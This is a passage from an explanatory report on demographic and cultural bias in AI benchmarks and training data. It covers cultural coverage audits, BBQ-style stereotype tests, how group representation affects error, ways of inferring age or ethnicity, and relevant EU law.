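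Culture may not explain all of that difference. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will almost certainly resemble the overall one. The humanities also account for 56% of the culturally sensitive questions but only 10% of the neutral ones, so a model that is good at history could rank higher on the sensitive questions for that reason alone. Singh and colleagues report that rankings were still less stable on culturally sensitive questions in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, so the unequal numbers can't be the only cause.

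The models were more accurate on the culturally sensitive questions than on the neutral ones, which included more science and medicine. Most of the culturally sensitive questions were about the United States and Europe, so this result doesn't show that the models were accurate about a wide range of cultures.

### What translation adds and loses

Translating MMLU is a cheap way to test models in other languages, and using the same questions makes the scores easier to compare. But the translated questions keep their original subject matter, so a model could do well on the law questions in Yoruba without knowing anything about Nigerian courts.

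Translation can also introduce errors. Global MMLU covers English and 41 other languages. Professionals translated or checked the questions in 14 languages, volunteers helped with 11, and the other 16 were translated only by machine. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine translations they checked, although some changes only made the wording more natural. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to be included in the volunteer group, so most of its questions could still be machine translations.

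A machine-translated test can favour the models it evaluates. Singh and colleagues tested models on human and machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Models generally did better on the human translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that these two models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well they understand Yoruba written by people.

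Developers still use translated MMLU. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes it among the tests of multilingual performance. A comment on Hacker News, a technology forum, gives June scores for the previous version, Claude Fable 5, of 93.2% on translated MMLU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, a test compiled from local exams in 44 languages. Scores this high make it hard to tell the best models apart, and an average over many languages can hide low scores in a few of them.

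### Mapping 277 cultural benchmarks

Many newer benchmarks contain questions about particular cultures. To find which cultures these benchmarks miss, Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted 277 cultural benchmarks and the 30.9 billion web documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 into the same grid of 19 world regions by 14 cultural categories, or 266 cells. They took 65 of the benchmarks from earlier surveys and found the other 212 through their own search. A cell counted as covered by the web text if it had at least 50 documents, and as tested if it had at least one benchmark.

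Every pairing of region and category had enough web text, but 56 (21%) had no benchmark. More than half of these were in four regions: the Caribbean (11 of the 14 categories), Central America (10), Central Asia (seven) and Middle Africa (six). Of the 56 untested pairings, 18 concerned values, 10 concerned the social context of an exchange, and 10 concerned what people are trying to achieve by it.

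The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers labelled whole benchmarks rather than individual questions. A benchmark with questions about clothing in Cuba and moral norms in Peru could therefore count as testing moral norms in the Caribbean. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed benchmarks published only in local languages or on local sites.

The Caribbean and several other regions also seemed to lack web text in the earlier version of the study, which included little of FineWeb's English text. These gaps closed when the researchers added the rest of the English text, even in Central Asia, where local languages supply 76% of the text. An audit that samples one language more lightly than others can therefore report a gap that doesn't exist on the web.

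The full result is weaker evidence than it seems, because 50 documents is a very low threshold. The method also spreads each topic across all 14 categories, often almost evenly, so a region with a few thousand documents will usually reach that threshold in every category, whatever the documents are about.

The topic labels were unreliable (kappa = 0.25 between the two people who labelled topics by hand), but this has little effect on the 21% figure, because every region has far more than enough text and the researchers labelled the benchmarks separately by reading their documentation. The benchmark labels were also uncertain, since the two researchers' sets of categories for a benchmark overlapped by 0.43 on average, on a scale from 0 (no shared categories) to 1 (identical sets).

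The choice of method matters more for individual locales, such as Chichewa in Malawi. The table shows how the results change when each topic goes entirely into one category.

| What a cell contains | Topics spread over all categories | Each topic in one category |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and a benchmark | 26.5% | 14.5% |
| Web text only | 63.9% | 34.0% |
| A benchmark only | 1.9% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 7.7% | 37.6% |

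The share of cells with neither web text nor a benchmark is almost five times as high under the second method as under the first. But the share with a benchmark (the first and third rows combined) is 28.4% in both columns, so about 72% of cells have no benchmark under either method.

Of the 5,826 locales, 863 had no region-specific benchmark. Many of these are probably unimportant combinations of language and country, such as a few Finnish pages with Peruvian web addresses, but 67 involve a country's main language. One of the 67 is Bosnian in Bosnia, which has 3 million documents. Chichewa in Malawi lacks both text and benchmarks in all 14 categories. This mainly reflects how little text there is, since its 546 documents would come to only 39 per category if spread evenly. Even British English, the largest locale, with 1.33 billion documents, has no benchmark in eight categories.

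The grid can also help developers explain a poor score. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, has benchmarks in six categories where web text is scarce, so a lack of training data is a plausible reason for a model to fail them. A model that fails a test of British customs probably does so for another reason.

### Whether cultural quizzes measure trivia

*Culture is Not Trivia*, a survey of cultural research discussed earlier, states a common objection to these tests in its title. A model might name every palace in Mysore and still suggest a rude way to address someone's mother-in-law. Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can't capture unspoken knowledge, rules of interaction or differences within a community.

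The material available for writing questions also skews which parts of a culture test sets cover. When Stepanyan and colleagues collected cultural items for 29 countries, landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the total because databases document them well. Food and clothing were harder to find, partly because they vary by region and change quickly. A benchmark that used these items in proportion would mostly test knowledge of landmarks and history. The team also matched each country with a single language, which leaves out much of life in India or Nigeria.

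However, the objection doesn't apply equally to all cultural benchmarks. Al Ghussin and colleagues list datasets by category, and norms and morals has the most, with 36, followed by factual knowledge with 32. Relationships between people has only seven. Factual questions are also useful because their answers are easy to check. A model that doesn't know what people eat at a festival can't help someone plan the meal, so a low score reveals a real weakness. A high score is weaker evidence, since a model can recall facts about a community without knowing how to treat its members.

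### How stereotype tests handle age, ethnicity and nationality

Other benchmarks check whether a model relies on stereotypes. One of the best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2022. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts BBQ for Spain, reports that the original covers nine attributes, including age, nationality, and race or ethnicity.

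A BBQ question describes two people and asks about one of them. For example, a 24-year-old and a 71-year-old might both start work at a phone shop, and the model has to say who found the new phones confusing. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. In a second version, an extra sentence reveals the answer, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

For questions without enough information, *PakBBQ* (2025), a Pakistani adaptation, gives the bias score as

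(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person − 1)

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 such questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and the opposite answer to five. Its score is 0.2 × (2 × 15 ÷ 20 − 1) = 0.1. If every answer is valid, this equals the 15% of stereotyped answers minus the 5% of opposite ones. A score of zero can therefore mean that the model always answers "unknown", or that it gives stereotyped and opposite answers equally often.

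Parrish and colleagues warned that their test was designed for English speakers in the United States. Researchers elsewhere have therefore translated the questions that still make sense, changed others and dropped the rest. They often drop the questions about ethnicity.

*BharatBBQ* (2025), the Indian version, dropped the questions about race and changed some about age and nationality. For example, it removed Iranians and Syrians from a question about a bombing because the Western stereotype behind it isn't common in India. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), the Filipino version, covers only gender and sexual orientation, so its scores don't measure bias related to age, ethnicity or nationality.

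*BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for Bangladesh. It keeps 21 of the 25 question templates on age, seven of them with changes, but removes the race and nationality categories. It also adds new questions about local prejudices. Some concern prejudice based on regional origin, including against Indigenous peoples, Rohingya refugees and tea estate workers. Others concern the political stereotypes that young adults are disengaged and older people defer to authority.

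The table shows how biased four models' answers were towards the stereotype on these new questions when the correct answer was "unknown". Each score is the share of answers that matched the stereotype minus the share that went against it.

| Model | Age and politics, English | Age and politics, Bangla | Regional origin, English | Regional origin, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.347 | 0.315 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
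| Qwen3-8B | 0.234 | 0.089 | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.415 | 0.351 | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.212 | 0.256 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no age bias but clear bias about regional origin, so a good result on one attribute doesn't guarantee the same on another. The two Qwen models showed regional bias in English but hardly any in Bangla. Across the new questions, all four models were right at least 96% of the time when the text gave the answer, so their stereotypes mainly affected questions the text didn't answer, where they should have declined to guess.

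These scores depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-4.1-mini's overall bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three versions. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Adapting American questions may not be enough to detect local prejudice. Qwen3-8B scored 0.106 in English on the adapted questions and 0.293 on all the new ones. The two sets cover different attributes, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that a model can look fairly unbiased on American stereotypes while repeating those of the country where people use it.

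The choice of annotators may also have affected which age stereotypes the test includes. Gomes and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three university students recognised its target and they rated the attitude as common enough. The annotators, mostly aged 20 to 25, rejected 38 of the 100 questions on age and politics, more than in any other new category. Some of the rejected questions may describe prejudices that older people would recognise.

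AVID (2026), a database of AI flaws, lists OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano as 90.4% accurate on the original BBQ. That figure doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes or which groups they concerned. Anthropic still ran BBQ on its September 2026 models, but the bias section of OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 lists only a test of "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot.

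### What BBQ-style tests can't detect

BBQ uses multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show what a model writes in response to open-ended prompts. A model could correctly answer "unknown" to every question about who struggles with technology, yet repeatedly write stories in which a grandchild takes over an older person's phone. Most BBQ questions also test for unflattering assumptions, so they are poorly suited to detecting the warm but condescending ageism found in generated stories.

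Test questions usually name the group, which may let a model detect that it is being tested for bias. In real use, a name, an address or a turn of phrase more often indicates the group. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) therefore replaced the nationalities in BBQ with names typical of each country, to compare a model's answers with and without the explicit label.

BanglaBBQ's new questions also compare groups on one attribute at a time, so they can't detect a prejudice that applies only to older Rohingya women, for example. They use standard written Bangla, so they don't test how models respond to regional dialects.

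### How far the tests cover age

Neither of the large audits described above can show how well benchmarks cover different age groups. Singh and colleagues labelled questions by culture, region and dialect, and Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted benchmarks by language, region and cultural category. A benchmark could count as covering Japanese customs even if every question reflected the habits of people in their twenties.

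BBQ tests for age stereotypes, but in only 25 of its 343 templates (7%). These templates, like BanglaBBQ's questions on age and politics, measure what a model assumes about people of different ages, not whether its answers are as useful to an 80-year-old user as to a 30-year-old. Tests of face and speech systems can compare accuracy by age, but many include few people over 65.

A study that reports age bias may not cover old age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small models to choose which of two first names better fitted a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, four of the models tended to prefer "older" names, meaning those popular in the United States in the 1980s rather than the 2010s. People given these names then are now in their late thirties or forties.

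Some of the preference was also reasonable, because the sentences included one about a 45th birthday and another about filing taxes, and a name from the 1980s fits both better than a name from the 2010s. To test for bias against old age, researchers would need names from the 1930s and 1940s, and sentences equally likely to be about an adult of any age.

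## Whether under-representation makes a model worse for a group

A benchmark can show that a model makes more errors for older people or for one ethnic group, but not why. Developers often assume that the group's share of the training data is too small and that more examples would close the gap, but the evidence is mixed. After Gender Shades, companies cut the error rates of their face analysis systems by retraining on more balanced data. In other experiments, researchers changed a group's share of the data and the gap hardly changed.

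### How error depends on the size of a group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a model in which a group's error is approximately

σ² × *n_g*^(−*p*) + τ² × *n*^(−*q*) + δ

Here *n_g* is the number of training examples from the group, and *n* is the number from all groups. The parameter σ² reflects how much the group's error depends on having its own examples, and τ² reflects how much it depends on having examples of any kind. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly these two parts of the error shrink as data grows. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer adds. Groups can differ in σ², τ² and δ.

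A simple version sets both σ² and τ² to 1, both exponents to 0.5 and the floor to 0.05:

error = *n_g*^(−0.5) + *n*^(−0.5) + 0.05

The table applies it to a dataset of 10,000 examples.

| Examples from the group | From the group's own size | From the total size | Floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 7.4% |

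The first 900 extra examples cut the group's error by almost seven percentage points, and the next 4,000 cut it by less than two. The floor is the same in every row, so even with a million examples, all from this group, the error would be 5.2%. Wrong labels, poor measurements and cases that the available information doesn't settle can all raise the floor. More records from faulty oximeters, for example, would not lower it.

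Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to five datasets. In one, a set of skin-lesion images, errors for patients aged 55 and over seemed to depend only on the number of images from their own age group, while younger patients benefited from images of both age groups. The older group's fitted *p* was 0.20, so doubling its images would cut its error by only about 13%. These estimates are rough, because quite different values can fit the same results.

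Another assumption of the model is that extra data never hurts, which isn't always true. In the full skin lesion dataset, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. The classifier did better on lesions from the other studies when it was trained without these images. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random cancer higher than a random harmless lesion, rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

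### Experiments in which different data helped

Many developers of image models keep only pictures with English captions. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy. They trained some models on images with English captions and others on images from the whole web, with the captions machine-translated into English. Because all the models were trained on English captions, the language of the captions can't explain the differences in accuracy.

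| Test | English pairs only | Worldwide pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Objects photographed in six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only models sometimes mistook non-Western landmarks for Western ones, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. They correctly classified 62.4% of household items from the richest homes but 29.9% of those from the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on the concepts chosen by Tamil and Swahili speakers.

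Every model trained on 10 billion pairs, so the worldwide images replaced some English ones, which may explain the loss on ImageNet. Mixing five parts English-only data with one part worldwide data avoided most of that loss, giving an accuracy of 46.4% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared training on 10 billion different image-text pairs with training on 100 billion, using the same amount of computing. One model's accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street photograph came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Recognising the items in the photographs is a more useful skill, but it improved much less. A larger model's error rate on that task fell from 48.6% to 47.4%, not much more than its improvement on ImageNet (25.6% to 24.9%). The extra web data had no effect on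 the models' biased associations between gender and occupation.

The same researchers trained a model on more examples in seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Maori, raising each language's share of the data from between 0.001% and 0.267% to 1%. Results for these languages improved, and results for widely used languages changed little.

Adding data for particular age groups can also reduce errors, but mainly for those groups. Chu describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues on software that estimates age from a photograph. In the original dataset, 87% of people were 30 or younger. After the researchers added photographs, the average error for people in their forties and fifties fell to about the level for those in their twenties and thirties. The researchers added few photographs of people in their sixties and seventies, and the errors for those groups were still about 17 and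 30 years, respectively.

Bahiru and colleagues built BalancedFace, a dataset designed to have similar numbers of faces in each of 189 groups defined by age, race and gender. They trained the same gender classifier on it and on two existing datasets.

| Women correctly classified | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| East Asian | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
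| Aged 20–29 | 89.1% | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| Aged 60–69 | 68.0% | 57.9% | 63.2% |

The gap between Black and East Asian women fell from 33 points with UTKFace and 20 with FairFace to nine, partly because the classifier got worse for East Asian women. The age gap shrank much less, from 21 points with UTKFace and 26 with FairFace to 19. The researchers split each dataset into training and test images, so the three versions of the classifier were also tested on different images.

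Speech and medicine provide similar evidence. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that rebalancing often narrows gaps in speech recognition by age, gender and accent. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which software that outlines the prostate in MRI scans worked best for both Black and White patients when its training set was racially balanced.

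### Why a gap can survive balancing

Some groups' cases are harder to classify, so a model can do worse for a group even when it is well represented. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained skin cancer classifiers on three mixes of ages. People aged 50 or under made up 35% of the youngest mix, 20% of the even mix and 5% of the oldest, while the share of people over 80 rose from the youngest mix to the oldest. The classifiers did best for the youngest group and worst for the oldest with all three mixes. This was true even of the oldest mix, which had about 117 training images of people aged 50 or under and 822 of people over 80.

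A group's share of the training data still had some effect, since most of the classifiers did better for people in their seventies when trained on an even mix of ages than on the youngest mix. Gaps between men and women depended more on the training mix than gaps between age groups did. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of cancer on older skin, but they did not test this.

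In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found that software that outlines tumours in breast cancer scans was less accurate for younger patients. When they trained a model on 349 patients from each of three age groups, it scored 0.730 for patients under about 40 and 0.770 for those over 55, on a scale from 0 (no overlap with a radiologist's outline) to 1 (an exact match).

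A second paper by the same team, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), looked for the cause. A gap of 0.036 remained even when each age group had the same number of easy and hard cases. Training on automatic outlines, which were less accurate for younger patients, widened it to 0.066. Poor labels also distorted the measurement. When the researchers scored the original balanced model against the automatic outlines, its gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040.

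Faulty automatic labels can't explain the original 0.040 gap, because the researchers trained and tested that model using radiologists' outlines. They conclude that younger patients' tumours are harder for a model to learn to outline, perhaps because younger women tend to have denser breasts. Radiologists may also find tumours in dense breasts harder to outline, so their outlines could still be somewhat biased.

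Balancing a dataset can even make a model worse if developers discard data to do it. Chu describes a study by Liang and colleagues that estimated people's ages from brain scans. The researchers cut 2,026 scans to a more age-balanced set of 782. The model's errors depended on people's real ages as much as before, and its average error rose from 6.8 to 8.0 years. A statistical correction to the predictions worked better.

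Under Rolf and colleagues' formula, balancing a dataset by discarding data from the majority can increase the minority's error. In the dataset of 10,000 people, with 100 from a minority, the minority's error was 16%. If a developer kept only 100 people from the majority, the total would fall to 200 and the error for both groups would be 22% (10% + 7.1% + 5%).

Labels can also be unbalanced between groups of equal size. Suppose a voice dataset has 500 people over 60 and 500 younger people, and a disease affects 300 of the older people and 100 of the younger ones. A model could label everyone over 60 as ill and everyone else as healthy, and be right 70% of the time without learning anything about the disease. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* warns about such shortcuts. The remedy is to balance the groups separately among people with the disease and people without it.

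### When a group's share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. A neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called a representation, before making a decision. If two groups have similar representations, the model can learn about one group from examples of the other; otherwise, it needs examples from both.

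The researchers measured the difference between two groups with the same label using the total variation distance, which is 0 when their representations have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap at all. They proved a limit for models in which only the last layer changes during further training. If the distance is at most ε, changing the groups' shares can alter a group's accuracy by no more than

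2ε + the change in overall accuracy

With a distance of 0.01 and no change in overall accuracy, the limit is two percentage points.

They then varied groups' shares from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant. The share of older patients made no difference to how accurately a model detected fluid around the lungs in their chest X-rays. However, a model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none from that source. In two large radiology models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average group accuracy by about three points.

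These results don't show that a developer can leave out older people. The chest X-ray model had already learned from a random sample of the same data before the researchers changed each group's share. Shares mattered more when they trained models from scratch, although again mainly for groups with distinct representations. The study also compared only two broad groups at a time, such as White and non-White, which could hide a smaller group that the model needs examples of. Young children are probably such a group for chest X-rays, because their heart-to-chest ratio is different.

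### Proportional, equal or larger samples

The right share depends on what the dataset is for. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users, and its developer can afford 10,000 training examples. The simple formula gives these error rates:

| Group's share of training data | Group's error | Everyone else's error | Overall error among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional) | 9.16% | 7.05% | 7.26% |
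| 19% | 8.31% | 7.11% | 7.23% |
| 50% (equal) | 7.41% | 7.41% | 7.41% |

A share of 19% gives the lowest overall error. Rolf and colleagues showed that, under their model, each group's best share is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(*p*+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. The small group's best share here is 0.1^(2/3) ÷ (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 0.19. Even a developer who cares only about average error therefore benefits from over-sampling a small group, if the groups are otherwise alike. The average barely improves, but the small group's error falls by almost a point.

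Equal shares are a better choice when the aim is similar error rates and the groups are about equally hard to learn. A harder group may need more than half the data. If its σ² were 2 instead of 1, it would need 8,000 of the 10,000 examples for both groups to have an error of 8.2%. If its floor were higher, the developer might be able to match the two error rates only by making the model worse for everyone else. The money would then be better spent on improving labels or instruments.

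Developers rarely know these values in advance, but a small pilot can help estimate them. Rolf and colleagues tried this with book reviews from two genres, using 2,500 reviews of each to choose the mix for a larger dataset. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than proportional or equal shares, without raising the overall error. However, the recommendations became erratic as the planned dataset grew. For 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

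Which people a developer adds also matters. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), researchers removed half the people of one ethnicity from a face recognition dataset. Models did better on that ethnicity when the researchers kept its most typical faces rather than its least typical. But choosing typical faces could leave out the people whom a system already recognises worst, such as the very old.

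Proportional samples are suitable for describing a population, for example to estimate how common a disease is or how many errors a system will make in everyday use. They can also be adequate for training when groups have similar representations, because more or better data of any kind may then help everyone. A test set for comparing groups needs enough people from each group, whatever its share of the population, because an error rate based on a few people is unreliable.

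## Finding out who is in a dataset

Developers need to know which examples belong to a group before they can change its share of a dataset or measure a system's performance on it separately. Most datasets don't include this information, so an audit starts by establishing the age, ethnicity or culture of the people shown in the data, the people who created it or the people who labelled it. If a teenager photographs his 90-year-old grandmother and a student writes the caption, an audit of faces will count only the grandmother.

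### Asking people

The most direct method is self-report, in which people describe themselves, as participants in Sony's FHIBE dataset did. It records how people identify within the options on a form. A woman with a Nigerian father and a Polish mother may tick "Black" on one form and "Mixed" on the next, so answers are least consistent for people who don't fit a single category. Self-reported ages are usually more reliable, but an 11-year-old may enter a false birth year to join a website with a minimum age of 13.

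Some people leave demographic questions blank. Suppose 20% of patients don't answer the ethnicity question, and 15% of those who do answer belong to a minority. The minority's true share could be as low as 12% (0.8 × 15%) if none of the blanks came from its members, or as high as 32% if all of them did. People who distrust the organisation asking, or fear what it might do with the answer, have more reason to leave the question blank, so the recorded share of a group with many such people will probably be too low.

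### Linked records and documentation

Researchers can also match people in a dataset to another source, such as a hospital register or a public biography. A birth date and the date of a photograph give someone's exact age when it was taken. Some refugees, however, have 1 January as their official birthday because nobody knew the real date. For ethnicity, the match only shows what another institution recorded, which may have been a clerk's guess. Matching fails most often for people who have moved or changed their surname, or whose name officials spell in several ways.

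If individual records are unavailable, a dataset's documentation may still describe the group. A dataset recorded in a university laboratory probably contains mostly students, and one from a children's hospital mostly children. Erdman and colleagues used documentation to estimate that MedSAM's training data included 14 children among 8,508 patients. This method can't show which examples came from those children, and it works worst for small groups that the documentation doesn't mention.

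### Names and addresses

American law has long barred lenders from asking most credit applicants about their race, with mortgages the main exception. Researchers and regulators have therefore estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines census figures on who has a particular surname with figures on where each group lives:

P(group | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(neighbourhood | group)

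Suppose 75% of people with a certain surname are White and 25% are Black. An applicant with that name lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 100,000 White Americans and one in 10,000 Black Americans. The neighbourhood therefore counts ten times as much towards "Black", and the probability that the applicant is Black is

(0.25 × 10) ÷ (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1) ≈ 77%

If the two neighbourhood figures were swapped, the probability would be about 3%. The formula assumes that people in the same group are equally likely to live in a given neighbourhood, whatever their surname.

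Inferring race from names and addresses is less reliable for people whose name or address is untypical of their group. In 2024, Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber reported that this method was most likely to misclassify members of minorities as White if they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. The people it still classifies as Black will then be poorer on average than Black people in general. Auditors who use these classifications to study loan refusals could mistake some of the effect of income for an effect of race and exaggerate the racial gap.

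First names give a rough indication of age. An American called Mildred is probably old, but one called James could be almost any age, because parents have chosen that name for generations. Name lists based on American births are also a poor guide to the ages of people born elsewhere.

### Classifiers for faces and dialects

Classifiers estimate age or ethnicity from a face, or dialect from a piece of writing. A face classifier measures how closely someone resembles faces that other people labelled, so it repeats their mistakes. It also tends to do worst on groups with few training examples, which are often the groups auditors are looking for. In one experiment described earlier, age-estimation software was wrong by about 30 years on average for people in their seventies. Auditors who relied on it could conclude that a dataset had no old people when it had many.

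Even an accurate classifier can give misleading results when a group is rare. Suppose 5,000 documents in a corpus of a million (0.5%) are in a particular dialect, and a classifier detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag 4,500 documents correctly and 19,900 incorrectly, so about 82% of the documents it flags will not be in the dialect.

| | In the dialect | Not in the dialect | Total |
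|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18% of the flagged documents are in the dialect (4,500 ÷ 24,400). If the dialect made up half the corpus, the same classifier would be right about 98% of the documents it flagged, so a classifier that does well on a balanced test set can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags in a web crawl. This is one reason to distrust counts of African American Language in web text. Native speakers found its features in only 23% of the pages that one classifier was most confident about.

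False matches can also hide a difference in performance. Suppose a model makes errors on 30% of documents in the dialect and 10% of all others. Its error rate on the flagged documents will be about 13.7%, because most of them aren't in the dialect. The gap of 20 percentage points will appear to be less than four.

Researchers can correct the count if they know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake:

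true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 0.5%. But if the researchers believed the false-positive rate was 1.5%, they would get 1.06%, more than twice the true share. They therefore need to measure the false-positive rate on documents from the same corpus. A slower but safer method is to have speakers of the dialect read random samples of both flagged and unflagged documents.

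### Web addresses

A web address can suggest where a page comes from, but not who wrote it. A Ghanaian nurse in Berlin may write about life in Accra on a site ending in .de. Many video sites use Tuvalu's .tv, and AI companies often use Anguilla's .ai, so counting pages by country code can attribute pages to these islands that their residents never wrote. The method misses the most people in places where writers rely on .com sites, which is partly why *FineWeb-CLaR* could assign a region to only about a quarter of its documents.

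### Labels from vision-language models

An auditor can use a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to describe the people in a photograph. Aubin and colleagues used one, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to label a sample of the MONET image dataset for age, skin tone, gender and cultural origin. They told it to look for clear evidence, such as local clothing, traditional buildings or signs, and to answer "unknown" if there wasn't enough.

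This instruction should reduce guessing, but it makes cultures easiest to detect when they look traditional. The model may label a woman in a sari outside a temple as Asian, and the same woman in a suit in an office as unknown. The results therefore measure how many images contain recognisable cultural signs, and are likely to miss people whose clothes and surroundings look much the same in many countries.

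Another problem is that the categories overlap. The list of cultural origins included both "European" and "Italian", and both "North American" and "Asian American", so the same picture could fit two of them. The age options included "adult", "middle-aged" and "elderly" but gave no age limits. A 60-year-old could fit any of the three, which makes it hard to compare the results with a census.

The model also labelled each image as a whole rather than each person in it. For age, it labelled the predominant group, so a photograph of a grandmother with four grandchildren might count as "child" or "mixed" but not "elderly". For skin tone, it estimated the average on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, so a picture of one person with type 1 skin and another with type 6 would average 3.5. Aubin and colleagues found that skin tones were concentrated around types 3 and 4, but averaging may have produced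 some of that pattern.

They caution against treating the labels as true of any individual and suggest checking them with other models or human reviewers, but other models may make the same mistakes. It would be more informative to run the labelling model on photographs of people who have described themselves, such as those in FHIBE, and compare its errors by age and ancestry.

### Whether to assign ethnicity by appearance

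Some researchers object to assigning ethnicity by appearance at all. A photograph can't reliably show someone's ancestry, customs or sense of belonging, and the people in it usually have no chance to correct the label. A tool built to count a minority can also help someone find its members. In 2020 the trade publication IPVM reported on a Huawei document describing a test of face recognition software that could raise a "Uyghur alarm". In MONET's documentation, Aubin and colleagues prohibit using the dataset for surveillance, but they released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use it for.

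People who defend labelling by group usually argue that a gap in accuracy between groups stays hidden if nobody measures it. The members of parliament in Gender Shades had not reported their skin types, so the study depended on labels that other people assigned. Without those labels, the companies whose products were tested would have had less reason to retrain them.

The strength of each argument depends on the harm. If a camera fails to detect people with dark skin, the relevant attribute is skin tone, which an auditor can record without guessing anyone's ancestry. Discrimination often depends on appearance too. For example, a shop guard may follow someone because of the ethnicity he assumes they have. But developers can't use photographs to find out whether a chatbot understands Roma users, so they need to ask people how they identify.

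### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects ethnicity more strictly than age. Its Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories, listed in the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, include race, ethnicity and religion, but not age. Inferring ethnicity instead of asking for it probably doesn't avoid the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveals a special category indirectly.

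Age is not on the list in Article 9. Developers still need an ordinary legal basis to record it, and a patient's age may be part of a health record that the article does protect. But Article 9 can't explain why papers from 2022 to 2025 gave annotators' ages for only 7.3% of labelling tasks. More likely, researchers didn't ask annotators their ages or didn't think the answers worth publishing.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems trained on data, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must examine their data for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Their training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and take account of where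 people will use it. The article doesn't set a minimum share for any group.

Checking for ethnic bias often requires data that Article 9 of the GDPR restricts. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the exception that Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created for this purpose. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a.

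| | Original AI Act | Since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use special-category data to find and correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers (organisations that use AI) of any AI system or model |
| Standard for using the data | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
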